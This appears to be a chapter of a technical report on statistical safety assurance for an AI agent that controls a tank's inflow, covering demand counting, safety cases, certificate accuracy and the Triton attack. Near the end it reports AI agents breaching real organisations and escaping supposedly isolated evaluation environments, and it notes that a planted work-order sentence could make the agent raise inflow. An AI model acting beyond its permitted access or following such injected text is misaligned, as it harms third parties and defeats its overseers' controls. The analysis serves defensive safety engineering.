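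One remedy is to pool records from many sites. If 300 tanks each place 0.5 demands a year on the same type of trip, the pool reaches 299 demands in about two years. But if ten of the tanks hold a liquid that foams, those ten would contribute only about ten demands, and ten successes support a PFD below about 0.26, not 0.01. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. All the sites must also run the same version, so a site that retrains its agent can no longer add to the pooled record.

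Testers can also create demands instead of waiting for them. If they feed simulated level readings to the trip's logic at one demand a minute, 299 demands take five hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that this approach could verify even their extreme target in 16 days for a system that normally receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. They saw little use for it in aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs a second and can't run much faster than real time. A trip rarely has to act, so accelerated testing suits it much better.

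These tests leave out the real sensor and valve. The simulated demands must also match the trip's operational profile, so if one real demand in 50 comes with a stuck pump, about one test in 50 should too. The fault-injection tests described earlier don't meet this condition, because testers deliberately choose the worst cases. An agent can also change the profile. Once the agent sets the inflow, a trip that used to respond to slow rises in level may have to respond to fast ones.

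Another approach is to use Bayesian methods to combine test results with other evidence. These methods start from an assessor's beliefs about the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and update them with each result, so optimistic starting beliefs can make the final estimate too optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit this risk. The assessor states only the few beliefs the evidence supports, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them.

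For example, suppose the trip's development records make an assessor 90% sure that its PFD is at most 0.001. The assessor has no view about the remaining 10%. The worst case for a claim that the PFD is at most 0.01 puts the 90% at exactly 0.001 and the 10% just above 0.01. After n successes, the odds in favour of the claim are then

9 × (0.999/0.99)ⁿ.

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 83 successes. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 326, more than the 299 in the simple calculation. The reduction to 83 comes entirely from the starting belief, which may be reasonable for a trip developed under IEC 61508 but would be hard to justify for a language model.

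In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software handles its next m demands without failing. This may be more useful to an owner than a limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD). They also warn that the most pessimistic assumptions for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

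### Proven in use

IEC 61508 lets designers support the use of existing software with its operating history, an argument known as "proven in use". Annex D of Part 7 gives the statistical guidance. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls its 2010 version sparse and sometimes misleading. In a mailing-list post, *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model* (2015), Ladkin mentions anecdotal reports of developers who took the required number of hours from the annex and asked assessors for approval, even though the software had been through many versions.

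Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the example of a company with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times what a SIL 3 claim needs at 95% confidence. But the operating system's memory carries over from one moment to the next, so the hours aren't independent trials. A more plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown. The exact series of inputs in that run will probably never occur again, so the company can't show that future use will match past use.

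Small differences in use can matter a lot. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. A long operating record that never included this combination is no evidence of how the software will behave in a plant where it sometimes occurs. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Its operating record wouldn't have shown this dependence until the first loss of signal.

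Staff must also have noticed every failure. If the tank's filter passes an excessive request but an operator happens to reduce the inflow a minute later, the level stays normal and the failure is logged as a success.

The third edition of IEC 61508 revises Annex D. IEC's 2025 draft has sections on when an operating history is a good guide to future use and on difficulties with statistical models of software. Voting on the new Part 7 has closed, but Genorma's standards catalogue still lists it as in development. Clearer guidance could prevent some bad claims, but it can't reduce the 598 tank-years.

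None of these methods accounts for attackers. A PFD is an average over the situations a system normally encounters, but an attacker looks for a situation in which it fails. If a certain sentence in a work order always makes the agent raise the inflow, the agent could run for years without encountering that sentence, then fail every time an attacker uses it. More failure-free hours won't address this risk, so the owner needs security evidence.

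### Why thousands of filter checks are not thousands of demands

The tank's agent sends a request every ten seconds, so the filter makes 8,640 checks a day. If each check counted as a demand, the filter would reach 299 demands in 50 minutes and 2,995 in under nine hours.

In most of these checks, the agent has requested a safe inflow and the filter only has to pass the request on, so they aren't demands. A filter that had stopped checking would also pass these requests on.

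The remaining checks come in clusters. Suppose the agent pushes against the limit three times in a month, for ten minutes each time. The filter corrects 180 requests, but within each cluster the level and outflow hardly change from one request to the next. If the filter handles the first request in a cluster correctly, it will almost certainly do the same for the other 59. The owner has therefore seen three demands rather than 180, and at three a month, reaching 299 demands would take more than eight years.

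For software that keeps information in memory, Ladkin and Littlewood count everything it receives between one reset and the next as a single input, and so as one trial. A filter that uses a log of earlier commands therefore completes one trial per reset, however many commands it checks in between. A barrier function uses only current readings, so it needs no reset, but its successive readings are still too similar to count as separate trials.

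Even a modest link between results can undermine a claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with a second parameter, λ, which is the chance that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals p, the results are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − p, so a million successes prove no more than one. For a PFD of 0.01 and 95% confidence, values in between give:

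| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 299 |
| 0.5 | 591 |
| 0.9 | 2,956 |

The owner rarely knows λ and can't learn it from a record without failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao found that a perfect record can inspire less confidence than one with a few failures. An unreliable system whose failures came in rare clusters could also produce a very long run of successes. If an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, further successes can eventually reduce that confidence.

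### A safety case for the tank

A safety case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about safety. The tank's safety case combines different kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. Its main claim is that the agent's upsets cause no more than 0.0001 overflows a year. This is the highest frequency the owner could defend if a spill would force an evacuation, so it leaves no allowance for overflows from other causes.

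The argument uses the product of three numbers from the risk calculation: 0.5 upsets a year, a PFD of 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm, and 0.002 for the trip. It holds only if the three are independent. The evidence below is invented for illustration.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes fewer than 0.5 upsets a year | Six tank-years without an upset, all with the same model and prompt | The record may include few pump failures |
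| The operator fails to stop fewer than one upset in ten | 59 successful drills, which allow for twice as many errors under real stress | Operators may expect a drill |
| The trip fails in fewer than two demands in 1,000 | Failure data and a proof test every three months for the hardware, plus 5,990 random simulated demands for the program | The tests can't find every failure |
| One fault can't defeat more than one of these protections | Separate sensors, valves and displays, and tests of the agent's access rights | Nobody may have thought of a particular shared cause |

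The weaknesses belong in the safety case, because an assessor needs them to judge the argument. They also add up, so if each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%. The owner could demand more evidence for each claim, or lower the tank's normal level so that the conclusion doesn't depend on every number being right.

Ladkin and Littlewood think that any safety case that uses statistics should document why those statistics apply. For the agent, the owner would have to explain what counts as an upset, how staff detect one, and why the next year should resemble the six recorded tank-years.

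The case should also state in advance what would refute it. If the true rate were 0.5 upsets a year, three or more in one year would happen only about 1.4% of the time. Three upsets in the first year would therefore be a strong reason to withdraw the claim, even if the trip stopped all of them.

### Which evidence lapses after a change

Operating evidence applies to the system that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. For the tank, the consequences depend on what has changed:

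| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The count of upsets, and simulator and shadow-mode results for the agent | Tests of the trip, the access rights, and the filter with the scripted maximum inflow |
| Reworded prompt | The same as for a new model, even if only one sentence is different | The same as for a new model |
| New tool, such as permission to stop the pump | The count of upsets, the list of hazards, the rules about sequences of commands and the access tests | Failure data for the trip's hardware |
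| Different ordinary level sensor | The filter's margin for sensor error, and tests of the agent with the old readings | Tests of the trip, which has its own sensor |
| Different process, such as a liquid that foams | Nearly everything, including evidence that the trip's sensor works | Proofs about the trip's program, such as that it closes the valve at a reading of 3.8 metres |

The trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) remains valid when the AI model is replaced, but the risk calculation does not, because the new model may drive the level up to the trip point more often.

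Impact analysis determines what the owner has to repeat. It traces a change through the system to find every claim the change could affect. IEC's draft of Part 7 lists it among the techniques for software, along with regression validation, which checks that a change hasn't damaged functions that should have stayed the same.

Suppose the owner adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to hold the level at 2.5 metres instead of 2. The line can't affect the trip's hardware, the filter's program or the agent's access rights, so the tests of those remain valid. But it leaves less time in an upset. With a surplus of 1 cubic metre a minute, the level reaches the trip point in 2.6 minutes instead of 3.6. The count of upsets starts again from zero, and the agent goes back to the simulator, shadow mode and limited authority. The operator's drills remain valid only if the level still rises from the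 alarm to the rim as slowly as in the drills.

Engineers can often show that a change to one function of conventional software doesn't affect another, but they can rarely show this for a learned model. After a change to the model, it is therefore safest to assume that all the evidence about its choices has expired. A change can invalidate the safety case even if it doesn't legally count as a substantial modification.

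The old model's record may still have some value. Salako and Zhao cite work by Littlewood and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference when evidence suggests that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. An owner could run both models through the same simulated upsets and use the results to justify some initial confidence in the new one. But a model that does better on average can still do worse in the rare cases that matter most.

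Frequent model updates may prevent the owner from ever completing the record. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, one tank can't provide six tank-years of evidence about any version. The owner would need 18 similar tanks running the same version for the full four months, and would finish collecting the evidence just as that version was replaced. The owner therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change. If a new version performs badly, the owner can restore the exact old model and prompt and rely on the old record again, as long as the rest of the plant hasn't changed.

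Evidence can also expire when nobody has changed the system. If a new customer takes liquid from the tank in large batches, the outflow may stop and start ten times a day instead of once. The model, prompt and sensors are the same, but the six tank-years of evidence were collected under a different operational profile. The owner should compare current conditions with those in the record at fixed intervals, not only after a planned change.

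## Do certified protections perform in the field as their certificates suggest?

So far, the tank's owner has relied on certificates for the trip's PFD of 0.01, which includes 0.003 for the level sensor. Plants have used such equipment long enough to compare certified values with maintenance records. Sensors and valves usually fail more often than their certificates imply, though estimates of the difference vary widely. Security certificates seem to predict field performance even less well, and there is almost no data to compare for AI agents.

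### Failure rates on certificates and in plants

*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is one of the broadest collections of failure data. It draws mainly on 10 to 15 years of data from 54 oil and gas facilities, most of them offshore, run by seven companies. Equipment experts and plant staff classified about 30,000 maintenance records by hand.

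Level transmitters, the kind of sensor the tank's trip uses, had 57 hidden dangerous failures among 542 devices at nine facilities between 2006 and 2019. That is 1.9 failures per million hours, or one every 60 years for each device. The rate is more than double that in SINTEF's 2013 edition, mainly because there were more data and levels are hard to measure in complex applications. One facility had a rate of 1.1 and another 5.3.

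If the tank's sensor had 1.9 failures per million hours and was tested yearly, its PFD would be 0.0083, nearly three times its certified value. This would raise the PFD of the whole trip from 0.01 to 0.015. At the worse facility's failure rate, the trip's PFD would be 0.03.

Ottermo and colleagues write that operating data often don't match makers' data and certificates. Harvey Dearden, a British consultant, has put rough numbers on the mismatch in an article for Control Global. He compared typical certified values with values from field databases:

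| Device | Years between dangerous failures, certificate | Years between dangerous failures, field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 1,000 | 150 | 6.7 |
| Level transmitter | 140 | 115 | 1.2 |
| Flow transmitter | 900 | 225 | 4 |
| Temperature transmitter | 2,900 | 150 | 19 |
| Remotely operated valve | 200 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Solenoid valve | 200 | 125 | 1.6 |

Dearden calls these values "ranging shots" and gives no sample sizes or periods. SINTEF's newer data also change the ratios. SINTEF's rate for level transmitters, one hidden dangerous failure in 60 years, is worse than either of Dearden's values. Its rate for pressure transmitters works out to one in about 240 years, better than Dearden's field value. The two sources may not count the same failures as dangerous, so an owner shouldn't apply any single ratio to all equipment.

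Plant records can also understate failure rates. exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, discusses a plant whose data put a valve assembly's failure rate at 150 per billion hours, when an offshore database suggested at least 2,000. In reviews of several companies' records, exida found that staff had missed failures, discarded them as "systematic", or collected data on control valves, which are less likely to seize because they move often.

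The equipment maker Emerson also says in its slides that a plant should count operating hours only from the day it began to record failures. If a plant installed its sensors ten years ago but has recorded failures for only the last two, counting all ten years makes the failure rate look like one-fifth of its actual value.

### Test results from Norwegian platforms

Havtil, Norway's oil and gas safety regulator, collects the results of routine tests from every production operator on the country's continental shelf. The table shows the share of tests that failed, averaged over the facilities. The long-run averages start in 2005, or in 2007 for the riser valves, which shut off the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed.

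| Equipment | Failed tests, 2025 | Long-run average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Pressure relief valves | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Safety valves inside wells | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, leaking | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% |

The norms in the table are industry targets rather than certified values, so the table doesn't measure how accurate certificates are. Detectors comfortably met their norm, while riser valves failed closing tests about twice as often as their norm allows over the long run. If failures build up steadily between tests, the average PFD is only about half the share of failed tests. However, Ottermo and colleagues warn that these statistics mostly leave out failures that staff discover between tests, which can make valves in particular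 look more reliable than they are.

Practitioners are also most doubtful about valves. In *Using Credible Failure Rates for SIS Ensures Process Safety*, Summers, Goble and colleagues (2023) announced a panel of specialists from a safety consultancy, a certifier and two industrial companies. The panel thought that many published failure rates were too low, especially for valves and other mechanical parts, and that plants were unlikely to achieve the SILs calculated from them. The abstract of the later journal article, which exida (2024) published, attributes these rates only to "some" manufacturers and "some" certifying agencies. Both abstracts report expert judgement and include no failure counts.

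### Certified controllers with basic security flaws

In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of products with weaknesses built into their design. CISA (2022) counted 56 vulnerabilities in the first release and issued advisories to plant owners. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* page now lists 61, in products from 13 manufacturers.

*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) gives the fullest account. It examined 45 product families, including PLCs and safety controllers, from ten large vendors and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every family. Yet 74% of these families held at least one security certificate.

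Many of the flaws were basic. Of the devices for which the check was relevant, 78% did not cryptographically verify that new firmware (built-in software) came from the maker. None of the products verified the origin of a new control program. Only 17% of the devices had a physical switch with separate positions for running and changing a program.

Wetzels and colleagues chose products that were common among Forescout's customers, so the sample wasn't random. Forescout also sells security products. Vendors disputed some of the findings, and 10 to 15 of these disputes remained unresolved, most of them with two vendors. Even if the vendors were right about all of these, dozens of other flaws would remain.

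Some of the certificates covered only the lowest security level, so buyers of those products shouldn't have expected protection against skilled attackers. But Wetzels and colleagues argue that assessors should have caught some of these flaws even under the standards they used. The researchers also found products that vendors advertised as based on IEC 62443, in some cases up to level 3 or 4, without a certificate for that claim.

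These results are several years old, and some makers have since corrected flaws. There appears to be no newer study of similar size that compares controllers' certificates with what researchers find in the devices. The Booz Allen tests in 2026 don't fill this gap, because the published accounts don't identify which devices were certified.

### The attack on a certified safety controller

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install malware known as Triton or Trisis. The controllers were Triconex units from Schneider Electric, certified for safety functions up to SIL 3.

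That certificate covered how likely the hardware was to fail dangerously and how carefully the maker had developed the product. It assumed that the owner would control who could change the program. At the plant, intruders got into a computer that engineers used to program the controllers. Staff had also left the controller's physical key in the position that allows program changes, against the maker's advice.

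The plant shut down in June 2017 and again in August. The security company FireEye, which investigated the second shutdown, thought the attackers had caused it by accident. A check between the controller's redundant processors failed, and the controller brought the process to a safe state.

The certified self-check therefore worked. But it reacted to a mistake in the attackers' software, so the shutdown is not evidence that the controller would have stopped a version without the mistake. The plant also restarted after the first shutdown without discovering the intruders. On the tank, an unexplained closure of the trip's valve deserves an investigation even if it did no harm. The yearly proof test should also check the position of any such key.

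### Six causes of the gap

The narrow scope of security assessments explains part of the difference between what certificates suggest and how protections perform in the field. Wetzels and colleagues explain that many assessments only confirm that a feature exists. An assessor may see a password prompt and record that the product checks passwords, even though only the engineer's computer checks them and the controller accepts commands from anyone. Assessors also tend to leave out manufacturers' proprietary communication protocols, because they take a long time to understand without documentation.

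Reliability certificates have a similar limit. According to Dearden, the analysis behind them covers failures of the device's own components under reference conditions. The earlier SINTEF handbook he cites estimates that only 30% to 50% of hidden dangerous failures in sensors and valves come from random hardware faults. If a certificate covers only those faults, the real failure rate would be two to three times the certified rate.

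The conditions of installation and use account for much of the rest. Dearden lists causes such as people standing on equipment, dripping water, scaffolding, lightning and blocked connections to the process. As a rough allowance, he suggests adding one dangerous failure in 300 years to the certified rate of each sensor and valve in ordinary surroundings, and one in 900 years for logic units. This raises the PFD of the tank's trip from 0.01 to about 0.014. Dearden admits that these figures have little scientific basis, but they are probably more realistic than no allowance.

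Optimistic failure data are a separate problem, because they make a certificate wrong even for the conditions it covers. exida explains that some makers calculate failure rates from returned products and delete any failure they blame on the customer. Many customers never report failures. Other makers test a valve by moving it repeatedly in a clean laboratory, which is a poor guide to how a valve performs when it sits still in a plant for a year.

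In *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year*, Goble describes an extreme case in which two certificates for the same solenoid valve gave dangerous failure rates that differed by a factor of more than 400. One implied a dangerous failure every 250,000 years and the other every 600. The certificate with the lower rate stated that it assumed ten demands a year. Goble suspects that its certifier relied on tests that move the valve repeatedly, leaving it no time to stick. The valve on the tank's trip may move only once a year, during its proof test, so the owner should use the higher rate. Goble works for exida, which issued the certificate with the higher rate and competes with the other certifier, but anyone with both certificates can check the assumption.

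Conditions can also change after certification. An agent may fill the tank faster or place more demands on the trip, as described earlier. Researchers also keep finding security flaws in products that haven't changed. Wetzels and colleagues trace one in ProConOS, which runs control code inside several makers' PLCs. The flaw's public record, from 2014, named only one maker's products. Two years later, the same flaw received a new entry for another maker's controllers, which didn't mention the first. Owners of other affected products, certified or not, may have had no warning.

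Even a well-designed trip is more likely to fail on demand when its tests are late. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in 2025 and was the largest since 2015. The backlog of safety-critical work fell somewhat, but several platforms still hadn't done that work on schedule. These figures may change, because the published report still contains a note to Havtil to update the charts in the chapter they come from.

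The last possible cause is that the applicant chooses and pays the assessor, so a strict assessor could lose customers to a lenient one. Assessments can differ widely, as the two solenoid valve certificates show, but that difference came from an openly stated assumption, and there is no evidence that payment influenced it. None of these field studies separates the effect of payment from the effects of the other causes, so its size is unknown.

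### Do certificates at least remove poor products?

Certifiers can fairly reply that they never promised a particular performance in a particular plant. A safety manual states the conditions of use, and an owner who ignores them can't blame the certificate. Certification could also be worthwhile if it removed the worst products from the market, even if the remaining ones failed more often than their certified rates. Dearden similarly thinks the real value of a SIL certificate may lie in the assessment of how the maker developed the product, rather than in the failure rate.

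Railway signalling provides some evidence that they do. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) estimated that signalling equipment whose makers claim SIL 4 had operated for about 300 million hours in units on board trains and 410 million hours in four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into each other's path. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of any of this equipment.

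Short calculated the accident rate as if one accident had happened, because a rate of zero would imply that accidents are impossible. This gives 1.4 accidents per billion hours. The stricter method from the previous section gives an upper limit of 4.2 per billion hours at 95% confidence. The railway standards associate SIL 4 with 1 to 10 unsafe failures per billion hours, so the accident record is good.

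Unsafe failures are more common than accidents, though, because a wrong signal does no harm if no train is near. Short personally knew of two or three such failures, and railways publish very little about them. He also had to estimate the hours from makers' sales literature. The record suggests that careful development to a demanding standard can produce very safe equipment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate. Signalling equipment is also used in more uniform and closely supervised conditions than equipment in most chemical plants.

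The 2022 study can't settle whether products with security certificates perform in the field as those certificates suggest. Every product family had at least one flaw, certified or not, but the certified families may have had fewer or less serious ones. Wetzels and colleagues didn't compare the two groups, and with about 12 uncertified families, they could have detected only a large difference.

Certification rules can favour the less safe product. Angela Summers, of the safety consultancy SIS-TECH, criticised the use of the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's failures that are either harmless to safety or detected automatically. Suppose one sensor fails ten times in a million hours on average, and nine of those failures are safe or detected, so its safe failure fraction is 90%. Another sensor fails once in a million hours on average, and half of its failures are hidden and dangerous,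 so its fraction is 50%. The first sensor can qualify for a higher SIL although it has twice as many hidden dangerous failures.

A convincing test would follow certified and uncertified devices of the same type in similar service and count the dangerous failures in each group. No such comparison appears to be public. Certification may well screen out poor products, but there is little direct evidence of how many.

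### Untested controls around AI

For AI, most of the evidence so far concerns whether companies have tested their controls, not how often the controls fail. In a Takepoint Research survey announced by Nozomi Networks (2026), just over a third of respondents had controls meant to protect AI tools from manipulation, but only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Only 11.9% had drawn up and checked a formal map of the AI decisions that could change a physical process, interfere with a safety system or interrupt operations.

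Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored the survey with the trade publication Industrial Cyber. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents, their jobs or their industries, so readers can't judge how well they represent plant owners.

The survey covered AI used for OT security, such as detecting intruders, rather than agents that run equipment. Only 5.0% of respondents had an AI agent in production for such a task, so many may have had few decisions to map. The 7.6% also excludes anyone who had tested the controls but was only fairly confident. Still, if both percentages refer to all respondents, only about one in five of those with controls was very confident because of tests.

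Honeywell's 2026 survey gives a different picture of how common such agents are. According to Trend, 23% of respondents said they used AI for autonomous or agentic threat detection. The two surveys asked different questions and probably reached different people, so neither percentage reliably measures use.

AI companies have also relied on barriers that failed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The evaluations, some of which dated back to April, were misconfigured. The models should have been able to attack only test targets.

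OpenAI had a larger failure earlier that month, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

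These cases suggest that the companies assumed the isolation worked instead of checking it. A harmless attempt to reach an outside address from inside the test environment should reveal a misconfigured boundary before a model runs there. The public reports don't establish whether anyone tried this, and a check at the start might not have caught every route that the agents later found. In POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues that operators of critical infrastructure should treat the escapes as near misses. None of the organisations in these cases was an industrial plant, but a plant owner who trusts a network diagram without testing the isolation from the agent's own account makes the same assumption.

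No company or regulator appears to have published figures on how often the run-time filters, access controls or operator approvals around industrial AI agents fail in the field.

Owners could produce such a rate as Norwegian oil companies do, by pooling their records and agreeing on what counts as a dangerous failure. This would be harder for AI agents. A level transmitter may stay the same for ten years, so 542 of them can form one sample. Owners of AI agents would have to record the model version, the prompt and the filter's settings with every failure, and each update would split the sample again.
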